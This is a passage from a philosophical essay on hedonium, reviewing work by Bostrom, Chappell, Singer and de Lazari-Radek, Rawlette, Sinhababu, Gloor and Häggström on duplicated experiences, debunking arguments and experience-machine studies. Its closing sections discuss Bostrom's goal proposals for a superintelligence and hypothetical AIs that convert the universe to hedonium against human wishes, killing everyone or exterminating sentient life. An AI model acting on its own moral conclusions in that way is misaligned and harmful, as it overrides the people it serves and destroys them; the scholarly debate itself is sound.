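The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as he thinks it probably is. Chance processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone does. If Unification were true, nobody could add a new pain or pleasure to the universe, and any ethics concerned with how our actions affect experience would be pointless.

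Bostrom's third argument is about evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 K. In a universe that contains every possible observation, some unlucky observers will get a reading of 3.1 K by mistake. If each observer's experience counts separately, correct readings vastly outnumber mistaken ones, so a reading of 2.7 K is evidence that the true temperature is near 2.7 K. If identical experiences merge, each possible experience occurs exactly once. There would then presumably be as many experiences of reading 3.1 K as of reading 2.7 K whatever the true temperature was, so neither reading would be evidence of it.

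Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, both receiving the same sensory input. Surgeons swap matching parts one at a time until all the brain matter has changed places. If you began as one of the brains, no single swap would move you, but you would end up at the other end of the table. Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two indistinguishable experiences throughout, whichever brain we decide has moved.

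On a mailing list, Bruno (2008) called Bostrom's argument from the infinite universe "wishful thinking", because a view can make ethics pointless and still be true. Bruno suggested that ethics would still have a point even if all experiences occur, because some would be rarer than others. But if an experience counts for more when more brains have it, a million copies of bliss count for more than one, so this defense of ethics isn't open to someone who hoped that Unification would make hedonium worthless.

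Duplication does not solve every problem that an infinite universe poses for the total view. If the universe already contains infinite pleasure, adding ten million units leaves the total infinite. To claim that hedonium improves such a universe, a hedonist needs a way to compare infinite totals.

Bostrom also asks when one experience becomes two. He imagines running a conscious program on a computer with copper wires, then sliding a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component. The signals flow as before, because no current was crossing the middle. But the two halves could now respond independently if their inputs differed, and Bostrom thinks this makes them two minds. If so, a maximizer could double the pleasure in a machine by splitting its wires, and keep splitting them until they were as thin as possible. It sounds absurd that insulation could double the amount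 of good in a machine, but a hedonist might compare it to a printer who gets twice as many books from the same weight of paper by using thinner pages.

Bostrom argues that a computer with unreliable parts that happens to run the program correctly might produce only a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85. The experience would feel exactly the same to its subject, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do. If the full experience has a welfare of 10, a million such machines would produce 8.5 million units of welfare. This is unlikely to lead a maximizer to buy cheap, unreliable parts, since a thousand components that each work 99% of the time would all work in only about one run in 23,000.

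### Near-copies

Even if Bostrom is wrong and identical experiences do merge, a maximizer could avoid most of the loss by adding trivial variations, as with the oysters. Suppose each mind's experience includes a background with twenty spots, each either slightly lighter or slightly darker. That allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different experiences. If the spots lower each mind's welfare from 10 to 9.99, a million minds with different experiences have 9.99 million units in total, 0.1 percent less than if identical experiences counted separately and no spots were needed. Each additional spot doubles the number of possible experiences, so 167 spots would be enough for more than 10⁵⁰.

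The differences have to be ones that the minds experience. On the distinctive feeling theory, the hedonium that uses the fewest resources might be a feeling with no background, and there may not be many ways to vary it. If there aren't, the maximizer would have to add something like a different patch of colour to each mind. This would use more resources, but without it a million machines would have only the value of one.

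If near-copies also merged into one experience, very different experiences would merge too. If experience A is the same experience as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. A long enough series of tiny changes leads from a blissful loop to an afternoon of writing music, so merging every neighbouring pair would make the loop and the afternoon the same experience. The Saturation View avoids this difficulty because it lowers the value of similar lives without requiring any of them to be the same experience.

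A person who dislikes hedonium gains little from Unification. They would have to accept that copying a brain in agony does no harm, and the maximizer would still fill the universe with minds that nobody could tell apart.

### Pleasure without happy lives

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the EA Forum, raises a different objection, which is that a maximizer with better technology could produce pleasure that isn't part of a life. Today, only creatures with lives feel pleasure, so anyone who wants more pleasure has to make some creature's life go better. A future maximizer could instead simulate a man about to propose to his girlfriend, let him hear her say yes, and run that moment in a loop. This would probably take far fewer resources than simulating the whole relationship each time.

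The people in such a future might not even have company. The essay compares them to players in the online game World of Warcraft, where the computing load rises steeply as players gather, because the game has to send each player updates on all the others. A hundred separate players need a hundred connections to the server. If they all interact, the game also has to track 4,950 pairs. Simulated people who know one another would need to represent one another's minds, which are much more complicated than trees and rocks. Simulating a thousand Robinson Crusoes on a thousand islands could be more efficient, even if each was somewhat less happy than he would be with friends.

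The essay's author would not want a universe filled with copies of one excited butterfly sipping nectar, even if that were the most efficient source of pleasure. A hedonist could answer that this will never happen, perhaps because pleasure requires consciousness and consciousness requires something like a human life. The author replies with an analogy to someone who thinks a country's GDP is what fundamentally matters, but admits they would stop pursuing it if it no longer made people better off. This person cares about people being better off, even if raising GDP always does make them better off. In the same way, anyone who would give up on maximizing pleasure if it stopped producing happy lives already values something other than pleasure.

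This is a good argument against hedonists who picture a universe of cheerful simulated civilizations, but not against those who would accept the butterflies. They can say that the man in the loop feels just what a real man feels when his girlfriend says yes, and ask what a history he never feels could add. If his joy depends on remembering the relationship, the simulation can include the memories. Armstrong's argument would help the essay here, because if memories mean something only when a mind has stored and used them, the loop might have to include much of the relationship.

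One hedonistic utilitarian replied below the essay that the best mental states are probably rich experiences, and that a mind's capacity for pleasure may grow faster than the computing power it uses. The commenter expects a maximizer to build connected minds that keep growing, not isolated loops. That may be true, but it only disputes what a maximizer would build and doesn't address the GDP argument.

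A hedonist could also say that pleasure counts only as part of a life. The essay's worry would apply much less to this view, but it is hard to explain why pleasure must be part of a life without admitting that something besides pleasure is good about lives. The requirement might also exclude the pleasures of some animals.

### People as containers

Peter Singer describes the total version of utilitarianism as treating sentient beings like "receptacles of something valuable", where breaking one does not matter if its contents can be moved to another without loss. Hedonium looks like the extreme case, since the maximizer breaks every existing receptacle and moves the contents to ones that need fewer resources. Chappell argues in *Value Receptacles* that utilitarians need not think of people this way.

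Chappell separates two reasons for relieving the suffering of a person, Bob. A utility fundamentalist wants the universe to contain less pain, and some of that pain happens to be in Bob. A welfarist wants to relieve the pain because it is bad for Bob. If both came to believe that some pain was good for Bob in itself, the welfarist would lose this reason to remove it, but the fundamentalist would remove it anyway. Chappell thinks that utility fundamentalism does treat people as containers, and that utilitarians should be welfarists.

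For a welfarist, hedonium is good only if it is good for someone, so pleasure without a subject would be worthless. A hedonist can reply that every pleasure has a subject, even if that subject exists for only a second.

A welfarist might still treat people as interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough anti-venom to save only one of two poisoned people and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. He thinks her mistake is to value only total welfare, and each person merely as a contribution to it. In his view, she should care about each person separately and be torn between them, even though neither has the stronger claim. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, a chapter of the online textbook on utilitarianism, also treats this worry about fungibility as deeper than the complaint that utilitarians allow trade-offs between people.

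Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, takes up an objection from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who suspects that Connie's view is a straw man. Lazar argues that total welfare is just everyone's welfare taken together, so nobody could value the total for itself without valuing the parts. But an example in *Value Receptacles* shows how someone could. A person offered equally pleasant massages of the left or right foot may be completely indifferent between them, because they want pleasure and each foot is only a way to get some.

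Chappell's distinction changes how a utilitarian should feel about a trade-off without changing which option is best. If turning a city into hedonium raises total welfare, a utilitarian who values each inhabitant separately has millions of reasons for regret that Connie lacks, but both rank the conversion as the better outcome. In *Equal vs Identical Value*, Chappell (2009) agrees with a commenter that people can be replaceable without being mere receptacles. This defends utilitarians against the charge that they disrespect individuals.

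He does offer utilitarians one reason to resist replacing people. Besides preventing good experiences, death can be bad because it cuts short someone's plans and projects, and that harm could outweigh a slight gain in happiness from a replacement. A strict hedonist can't accept this reason, because cutting a project short causes no displeasure if nobody feels disappointed. Utilitarians who do accept it would still have to weigh the harm against the gain from hedonium, which would be large.

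The minds in hedonium are also the hardest case for Chappell's own proposal, because they do not exist yet, and nobody can care about a particular mind that may never exist. Chappell suggests that we can still have separate desires about possible people, such as a desire that Bill has a happy child and another that Max does. If only Bill has one, we can regret the absence of Max's. But these desires differ because they involve two real people, Bill and Max. A critic might say that it only makes sense to be indifferent about whether the hundredth child born in 2500 is a boy or a girl. Chappell is not sure the critic is right, and adds that if distant future people are interchangeable, every moral theory has to accept that. Indifference is even harder to avoid with identical blissful minds, since only their locations differ.

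Chappell thinks there are grounds for regret when someone who exists, or will exist anyway, loses a benefit, but not when we could have created a different, happier person instead. He leaves open whether we should also give existing people priority over happier new ones. A utilitarian who did so would have a reason not to turn people into hedonium, but no reason to avoid converting an empty galaxy.

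## The argument that the outcome would be correct

Turning an empty galaxy into hedonium would kill nobody. People who still object must think that the galaxy has some better use, and the strongest reply is that they have no good reason to think so. The reply combines a claim about where moral beliefs come from with a claim about how people know that pleasure is good. If both claims are right, pleasure is still good, and the horror at hedonium is only a by-product of evolution.

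### Evolution and impartial benevolence

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it rational to aim at everyone's good, but just as rational to aim only at one's own. When the two aims conflict, there seems to be no rational basis for choosing between them. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) try to solve this problem, which Sidgwick could not solve, by arguing that we have more reason to aim at everyone's good.

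The case starts from the philosopher Sharon Street's sceptical argument that natural selection favoured whatever moral beliefs helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those beliefs were also objectively true. Darwin had suggested that if people lived like bees, mothers would think they ought to kill their fertile daughters.

*Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity* (Hauskeller 2015) reports that the two philosophers find this argument persuasive on the whole but exempt universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good matters equally. Someone who acts on this principle will tend to leave fewer descendants, so natural selection is unlikely to have produced the belief directly. They attribute the belief to reason instead. People may have evolved the ability to reason because it solved practical problems, and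 then found that it also let them grasp truths of no use for survival, in advanced mathematics and in ethics.

A joke by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane helps to compare the principles. Asked whether he would die to save his brother, he said no, but he would for two brothers or eight cousins. On average, a full brother shares half of a person's genes and a first cousin an eighth. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) point out in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* that two and eight are only the break-even numbers. The table gives the smallest number of people for whom each principle would require you to die, if all the lives are equally good and you have no special fondness for anyone.

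| Principle | Siblings | First cousins | Unrelated strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread your genes | 3 | 9 | No number |
| Seek only your own good | No number | No number | No number |
| Universal benevolence | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Roger Crisp objected that evolution would not select for pure egoism either, so egoism should resist debunking just as well as benevolence does. Singer and de Lazari-Radek grant the point about evolution, but reply that looking after oneself normally helps a person reproduce, while making sacrifices for strangers normally hinders it. They call their argument persuasive but not decisive.

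Crisp (2025) has since moved towards their view in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, an article that borrows their title. He imagines visiting one planet whose rational beings are prepared to sacrifice value for no reason, and another whose rational beings are entirely unselfish. He finds the first group's rationality more open to doubt. He also thinks no reasonable person could deny that we have a reason to produce the most happiness when everything else is equal. But hedonium and a civilization always differ in more than the amount of happiness, so a critic can accept this claim and still hold that losing the civilization matters.

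Hauskeller makes the more basic objection that a belief can lack a direct evolutionary explanation and still be false. If people believe in universal benevolence because a general ability to reason happened to lead them to it, that explains the belief whether or not it is true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that reason may not have evolved as a single ability. Mathematical and deductive reasoning take place in different parts of the brain, and moral reasoning may have evolved separately.

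### From benevolence to hedonium

Universal benevolence does not say what anyone's good consists of. If only free action by moral agents had value, the principle would tell us to promote that, and hedonium would be worthless. The route to hedonium therefore needs several more claims:

1. *Everyone's good counts equally.* De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend this in their 2012 article.
2. *Pleasure is the only thing good in itself.* They defend this in their book *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), though cautiously.
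3. *The best outcome has the greatest total of pleasure, including the pleasure of beings who do not exist yet.* They lean towards this in the same book.
4. *Hedonium would contain more pleasure than anything else made from the same resources.* This is a claim about physics and minds, and their argument does not supply it.
5. *People recoil from hedonium for reasons that have no connection with the truth.* This extends their method to a new case.

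In his review, *The Point of View of the Universe*, the philosopher Bart Schultz describes how they reach the second claim. They find no satisfactory version of the theory that people's good consists in getting what they desire. They also reject lists of several goods, partly because hedonism can count as a list with one item. That leaves Sidgwick's view that only desirable consciousness, or pleasure, is good in itself. This argument by elimination depends on the case against each rival, and people who recoil from hedonium will want a reason to limit the list to one item.

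Schultz finds them less confident about population. They call Sidgwick's total view straightforward and consistent, but acknowledge that it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, which is deeply counterintuitive. Like McTaggart, who accepted that a long enough oyster's life would be better than a human one, they are willing to accept the result of adding up value even when it conflicts with intuition.

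Singer and de Lazari-Radek apply their theory even to a choice of sorbet. Suppose you like strawberry more than toffee, but choose toffee. They say you have done something wrong, though not very wrong, because you have brought less goodness into the universe and nobody else has gained. They expect many people to find this absurd, and suggest that we keep moral criticism for cases where more is at stake. By the same reasoning, leaving a galaxy's worth of pleasure uncreated would be an enormous wrong, with enough at stake to warrant moral criticism.

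They also admit that they have no settled account of pleasure. If it is one particular kind of feeling, they need to explain why only that feeling has value, and why it would be good for someone who did not want it. Recent work in neuroscience has also made them unsure whether pleasure and pain lie on one scale. If the two are on separate scales, a hedonist has two values to balance. This would be awkward for the reduction, but a civilization might still compare badly with hedonium, which would have more pleasure and no pain.

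### Knowing pleasure's value by feeling it

Some hedonists think they can establish that pleasure is good without first ruling out its rivals. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette claims that we observe the goodness of pleasure whenever we feel it. She imagines a scientist listing all the qualities of human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette thinks these two qualities give us our idea of something being good or bad in itself, and that being good in itself means having the first quality.

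The usual objection to definitions like this comes from G. E. Moore, who noted that people can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good. Rawlette answers that they may be asking whether it has good effects, or whether it is good overall. Nobody can sensibly say that pleasant feelings are bad in themselves in every way. That seems right, but it shows only that pleasure is good in some way. Her definition also implies that nothing else could be good in itself, and the same test counts against that claim. "A real friendship is good in itself" may be false, but it doesn't sound like a misuse of words.

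Her best evidence concerns pain. Patients who have taken morphine, or had certain kinds of brain surgery, sometimes report that they still feel the sensation of an injury but no longer mind it. Rawlette thinks the missing part is a feeling of badness. She also describes how Paul Brand, a doctor, made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. The sensors warned patients when they were damaging a finger or toe, but the patients carried on because the warning did not hurt. She concludes that the mind needs a signal that is both felt and motivating. The gloves are good evidence that pain motivates people in a way that information does not, but they don't show whether one person's pain gives everyone else a reason to act.

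Rawlette thinks the value of a feeling doesn't depend on who has it. She says a person in pain feels that anyone who can help should help, and nothing in the feeling refers to one person in particular. She also doubts that there is a lasting self whose future feelings deserve special weight. On her view, two pleasures that feel equally good have equal value in themselves, even if one belongs to a torturer and the other to someone nursing an injured bird. The torturer's cruelty is terrible because of its effects. By the same reasoning, bliss in a tiny mind cut off from the world is worth as much as equal bliss in a rich human life.

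Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, reaches pleasure by doubting everything else. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
2. People disagree widely about fundamental moral questions, so moral error is widespread.
3. When error about a topic is widespread, we should keep only beliefs that come from a reliable process.
4. Looking inward at our experience is reliable, and it tells us that pleasure is good.
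5. No other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable.
6. So we should keep the belief that pleasure is good, along with whatever it entails, and give up our other moral beliefs.

One of Sinhababu's examples of moral disagreement comes from the *Odyssey*. After Odysseus kills the suitors who have occupied his house, his son Telemachus hangs twelve servant women, partly because they slept with the suitors. Nobody in the poem seeks revenge for them, and the story still ends happily. Sinhababu thinks that a culture that could enjoy this ending disagreed with ours about morality, not merely about the facts. He compares hoping that you are one of the few people with sound moral beliefs to doubting that you have an appendix because nobody has looked inside you. What investigators find in other people is also evidence about you.

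He adds that even where people agree, something other than truth may explain it. For example, parents do much of the teaching, which may be why most cultures teach that children should look after their elderly parents. He allows that a moral belief other than "pleasure is good" might happen to be true, but thinks we have no reliable way to find out. He therefore doubts, rather than denies, that friendship and variety are good in themselves.

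Sinhababu adds a second argument in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*. He proposes that something is good exactly when it should please every possible being that can perceive moral value, and that only pleasure meets this condition. If he is right, the many people who are appalled by hedonium are misperceiving its moral value.

Hedonists can also argue from suffering. Imagine a universe filled with identical minds, each trapped in the same moment of unbearable agony. It contains no variety, no real events and no lives in the ordinary sense, yet it seems about as bad as a universe could be. Hardly anyone would say that the millionth copy of the agony matters less because it is a copy. If sameness doesn't make agony less bad, a critic needs to explain why it makes bliss less good. The critic can answer that good and bad need not be symmetrical. A single serious illness, for example,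 can ruin a life, though no single pleasure could make one complete. But the agony example is probably the hardest case for anyone who objects to hedonium's uniformity.

### Explaining the recoil

Rawlette offers a general reason to distrust people's horror at hedonium. We often judge a situation by imagining it and noticing how we feel, but on her view its value depends on the feelings of those in it. A universe could horrify everyone who imagined it even if no one in it felt any horror. This will not persuade anyone who thinks that value depends on more than feelings. To persuade them, a debunking argument has to identify a cause of the horror that would operate whether or not hedonium was bad.

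Hedonists can trace boredom, our dislike of repetition, to evolution, as they do in their reply to Yudkowsky. The Saturation View raises the question of whether this evolved dislike explains every considered preference for a varied universe.

Another possible cause is attachment to our own kind. Rawlette, following Singer, notes that people have repeatedly given less weight to those of a different race, sex, class or religion, and have later recognized this as prejudice. She argues that preferring human pleasure to animal pleasure is a similar mistake, and that a very happy pig may have a more valuable life than a barely happy human. The minds in hedonium would be stranger to us than pigs, so we should expect to undervalue them. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that these minds' pleasure matters. It has less force against someone who agrees that every blissful mind matters as much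 as a human one but still wants the universe to contain something besides bliss.

People are also bad at picturing large numbers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene, who suggests that our intuitions barely respond to the difference between 100 million and 10 billion. Someone comparing hedonium with a civilization may therefore underestimate how much more pleasure the hedonium contains.

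A comparison with smaller numbers avoids this problem. Suppose one world contains 100 identical minds, each with 10 units of welfare, and another contains 100 people who lead different lives, also with 10 units each. Both worlds total 1,000, so hedonism and the total view together rank them as equal. Anyone who prefers the varied world cannot be failing to grasp an enormous sum, though the preference may still come from boredom or from attachment to creatures like us.

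### The experience machine

The evidence on how far to trust intuitions against hedonism comes mostly from studies of a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you like by stimulating your brain, and once inside you could not tell them from reality. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have the experience of it. If they are right to refuse, something matters besides pleasure.

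Rawlette thinks a hedonist could also refuse to plug in, because a person in the machine cannot notice a danger, repair a fault or help anyone else. She says that if the machine were so perfect that none of this mattered, people would have little left to use their intelligence for outside it, and plugging in would look less crazy.

People may also refuse because they dislike giving up the life they have. Greene proposed a test in which you wake in a white room and a woman tells you that your life so far has been a program you chose about forty years ago. You can return to it, forgetting the interruption, or leave for good. If you would go back to your simulated life but would not enter Nozick's machine, a preference for the familiar may explain the difference.

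In a study published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard ran a version of this test with 72 undergraduates in the United States. He asked them to imagine learning that they were already in a machine, then asked whether they would disconnect. He told some of them nothing about their real life, some that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and the rest that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people refuse Nozick's machine more because they want to keep things as they are than because they value reality.

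Dan Weijers gave students a version of Nozick's choice, and 84% refused to connect to the machine. In a later version, also published in 2014, he tried to remove the familiar option. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Participants say which would be best for him from now on. Either choice will give him a very different life that he cannot compare with his old one. Opinions on this version were much more evenly divided, and Weijers concluded that this fairer test gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being.

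Other researchers changed the experience machine thought experiment. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that alters experience, and with another that improves a person's abilities. Kelly Inglis asked about a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure without any simulated world. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked academic philosophers whether they would enter the experience machine.

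| Study | Option | Share choosing or approving it |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, knowing nothing about real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay, with a prison as the alternative | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay, with a rich life in Monaco as the alternative | About 50% |
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the experience pill | 53% |
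| Hindriks and Douven | Take the pill that improves abilities | 89% |
| PhilPapers Survey | Enter the machine | 13% |
| Inglis | Pure pleasure for everyone | 5.3% |

In the survey of philosophers, 77% said they would not enter the experience machine. They have presumably thought about the case more carefully than most students, but knowing an argument well doesn't remove a preference for the familiar, and some might refuse because other people depend on them.

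De Brigard's groups were small, with about 24 people each if they were equal in size, so the figures for people told nothing and people told about Monaco are practically the same. The prison figure is clearly different, but hedonists and their critics both expect people to avoid a miserable life. The other two results are harder for the hedonist to explain. About half of the participants wanted to leave a life they knew for a real one they didn't know, although nobody had promised them more pleasure. A preference for the familiar cannot explain this. Curiosity might, or they might care whether their lives are real.

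The studies therefore weaken the argument from Nozick's machine without showing that its opponents are right. They are even less relevant to hedonium. The machine would give a person a varied life of apparent friends, discoveries and adventures that lacked only reality, while hedonium would remove the variety as well. Someone could happily enter the machine and still think that a universe of one repeated moment was a waste. Inglis's pure pleasure is the closest of these options to hedonium, and it was the least popular. But her question was about what should happen to people who already exist, so fear of losing one's own life could have influenced the answers.

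A thought experiment by Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against the idea of objective moral facts, removes some of that fear. Two lovers, parted for eleven years, promised to look for each other and have only recently given up, each believing the other is dead. You know that they are standing in queues a few kilometres apart, each about to enter a machine that will provide a perfect virtual reunion. Under hedonism, you should say nothing if the virtual reunions would be at least as pleasant as the real one and would come sooner. Many readers will want to tell the lovers anyway. These readers' own lives are not at stake, so their reluctance to stay silent must have some other source.

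### Whether debunking spares pleasure

The philosopher Guy Kahane thinks utilitarians should give up evolutionary debunking altogether. In *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), he grants for the sake of argument that de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right about benevolence, then applies the same test to beliefs about pleasure and pain.

Their book, as quoted by Schultz, sets out three conditions for the most reliable kind of intuition. It must seem self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers must independently agree with it, and there must be no plausible explanation of it as the product of a process that does not track truth. The belief that pain is bad clearly fails the third condition. Kahane quotes Street, who asks us to imagine a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking. Such a creature would leave few descendants, so evolution would favor creatures that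 treat pain as bad, whether or not it is.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore face a dilemma. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, their argument against egoism succeeds, but nobody has a justified belief that pain is bad or pleasure good. If those beliefs can be justified despite their evolutionary origins, perhaps the belief that we should favour ourselves and our families can be too. On the first option, people should promote everyone's good impartially but do not know what that good is. An optimizer could not determine from that principle alone whether to build hedonium.

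Their 2012 article answers that if every theory of well-being is open to debunking, this gives no reason to prefer one over another. Kahane replies with an analogy. Suppose the members of a cult disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. They should stop believing that he is great, rather than go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the greatest.

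Debunking the recoil has the same problem, because evolution shaped our attraction to pleasure as much as our boredom. Kahane notes that some theories of well-being are much easier to debunk than others. Hedonism looks like one of the easier ones, since effects on reproduction more readily explain why we value sex than why we value, for example, understanding abstract mathematics.

Rawlette and Sinhababu have an answer that de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument lacks. Evolution explains why broken bones hurt and sugar tastes pleasant. But if we can examine the pleasant taste and find goodness there, it does not follow that evolution tricked us into thinking the taste is good. Sinhababu (2024), in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, adds that calling an experience subjective means only that it is internal to the mind, so facts about it can still be objective. On this view, boredom gives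 no similar evidence about the universe, because introspection reveals only an unpleasant feeling.

The case for hedonium requires introspection to show much more than that pleasure feels good, though it does not require our belief in the value of pleasure to be free of evolutionary influence.

### How much introspection can establish

Carlsmith uses "meta-ethical hedonism" to refer to arguments that only pleasure and pain matter because we have direct access to their value, and he thinks these arguments are bad. Gloor explains one way they can go wrong. He thinks "pleasure is good" can mean two different things. The modest claim is that pleasure is always unobjectionable, other things being equal, and is often something people come to want. The ambitious claim is that we should pursue pleasure with an optimizing mindset, which implies that more pleasure is always better than less and that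 no state without pleasure is desirable in itself.

Looking inward may well support the modest claim. The ambitious claim is about how to treat pleasure in every situation, and Gloor doesn't see how the feeling of a pleasure could settle that. A person enjoying a warm bath can notice that it feels good, but not that a universe with two such baths would be twice as good as a universe with one, or that nothing else has any value.

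The argument for hedonium depends on the ambitious claim. Someone who accepted only the modest one could be glad that a blissful mind exists but see no reason to make another, or could enjoy pleasures as they came and use the galaxy for something else. Gloor says that he would not be motivated, for his own sake, to work hard in order to live happily for millions of years, though other people and personal meaning do motivate him. A hedonist can say that Gloor is making a mistake, but has to identify it without assuming that more pleasure is always better.

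This difficulty also arises within Sinhababu's own argument. He notes that hedonism leads to utilitarianism only when combined with suitable principles about adding up pleasures and acting for the best consequences. If introspection is the only reliable source of moral beliefs, those principles must also come from introspection or follow from what it reveals. Rawlette's reasons for caring about other people's pleasure go further, since they would make pleasure count wherever it occurs. But someone could care equally about everyone and still hold a person-affecting view of populations.

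Gloor suspects that many hedonists accept the ambitious claim because they want a theory everyone could agree on, and a simple theory looks more promising than a complicated one. He does not object to people adopting hedonism as their own goal, but they could not then call hedonium the correct outcome or tell people who recoil from it that they are wrong.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's second condition, the independent agreement of other careful thinkers, is also a problem for the ambitious claim. Almost everyone agrees that pleasure is good, but many careful philosophers deny that it is the only good. Crisp thinks people should suspend judgment when they face this kind of disagreement, unless they have good reason to think they are better judges than those who disagree. He allows that a view may still seem true to them. A hedonist who took this advice might still find hedonium the best imaginable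 use of a galaxy, but would not treat that conviction as knowledge.

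## Bostrom's proposal to keep one galaxy

Someone may have to give a powerful AI its goals long before philosophers agree about hedonism. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a proposal he calls moral rightness, which would leave the question to the AI. Its goal would be to do whatever is morally right, and it would use its greater intelligence to work out what that is. If the AI concluded that there are no suitable moral truths, it would switch to another goal or shut itself down.

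The main alternative is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI's designers would have to decide whose wishes to include, and whether to count those of animals, digital minds and future people. Moral rightness avoids that decision, and it would make the AI act well even if humanity's considered wishes turned out to be odious. But the morally right action might be terrible for humanity, and people might reject it however well informed they were.

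### Permissible instead of right

Bostrom then considers a less demanding instruction. Among morally permissible actions, the AI should take one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. It should shut down if the instruction has no clear meaning, if there are no objective moral truths, or if its makers acted wrongly in building it.

How much this protects people depends on which ethical theory is true. If morality consists of a few basic constraints, such as a ban on killing, many actions are permissible, and people's wishes decide among them. But under hedonistic consequentialism, as Bostrom defines it, an action is permissible only if no other feasible action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. Sparing humanity would produce slightly less pleasure than converting it to hedonium, so it would be impermissible. People's wishes could only break exact ties,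 such as between two equally pleasant kinds of hedonium. Under either instruction, the AI would turn the accessible universe into hedonium, and everyone would probably die. Bostrom adds that they would lose more than an ordinary lifespan, because a friendly superintelligence could have given them far longer and richer lives.

This could happen even if nobody who built the AI was a hedonist. As Bostrom says in a note, the outcome depends on which ethical theories the AI believes. An AI that gave hedonism a 60% chance of being true would have to weigh the probability that an action is wrong against how wrong it would be. It might then spare people, if killing everyone is monstrous according to the other theories. But it might also kill them even if it thought hedonism much less likely, because a universe of bliss would be so enormously valuable if hedonism were true.

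### The Milky Way preserve

Bostrom suggests a compromise. The AI would convert about a hundred billion galaxies, almost the entire accessible universe, into hedonium but leave a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years.

If every galaxy can hold the same amount of pleasure, giving up one in a hundred billion reduces the hedonist's total by 0.000000001%. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) puts the number of galaxies humanity could affect at 20 billion, which would raise the loss to 0.000000005%.

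Bostrom says he would be inclined to keep the galaxy. He accepts that this means sometimes preferring an impermissible action to a permissible one, but thinks someone can do this and still place great weight on morality.

The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, he points out that the hedonium in other galaxies will exist whichever option Bostrom chooses, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. Preserving it might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings there instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Häggström argues that if hedonism is true, this would be far worse than any other immoral act ever carried out on Earth. He compares defending the loss as a small fraction of the total to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. One person in seven billion is about 14 parts in 10¹¹, so the murder would remove a larger fraction of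 humanity than the preserve would remove from the hedonist's total.

Häggström is right about what the total view implies, because a galaxy of bliss adds the same amount to the total whether it is the only one or one of a hundred billion. The fraction of galaxies that people would give up for morality is relevant to judging their motives, but it does not make the pleasure lost by keeping one galaxy matter less. Häggström still shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, though he says he doesn't know what he would do if the choice were his.

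He also describes a case in which the calculation fails. In it, evolution has deluded people about their own happiness, and every being that can feel anything must suffer more than it enjoys. The highest possible total of pleasure minus suffering is then zero, so an AI that followed hedonistic utilitarianism would exterminate all sentient life. A preserve would contain all the suffering left in that universe, so nobody could defend it as a tiny sacrifice of pleasure.

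In *Superintelligence 24*, a LessWrong reading group's discussion of the passage, one commenter found Häggström's objection inhuman. The commenter thought that people who managed to build a safe AI and spread more good than anyone had ever imagined should be allowed to keep a garden for themselves. The commenter also argued that adding value to an infinite universe is difficult, but that argument would equally excuse keeping every galaxy.

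People may not get to choose whether to set a galaxy aside. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the compromise "astonishing" and considers what happens if three disputed claims are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent who learns them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it holds and hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality, even an AI built to make paperclips would eventually switch to making hedonium, and writing an exception for the Milky Way into its goals would not protect it.

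Häggström doubts that the combination holds. If it doesn't, people may be able to give an AI whatever goals they like, and they might then have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. Bostrom's compromise applies to this case.

### Whether a hedonist should accept

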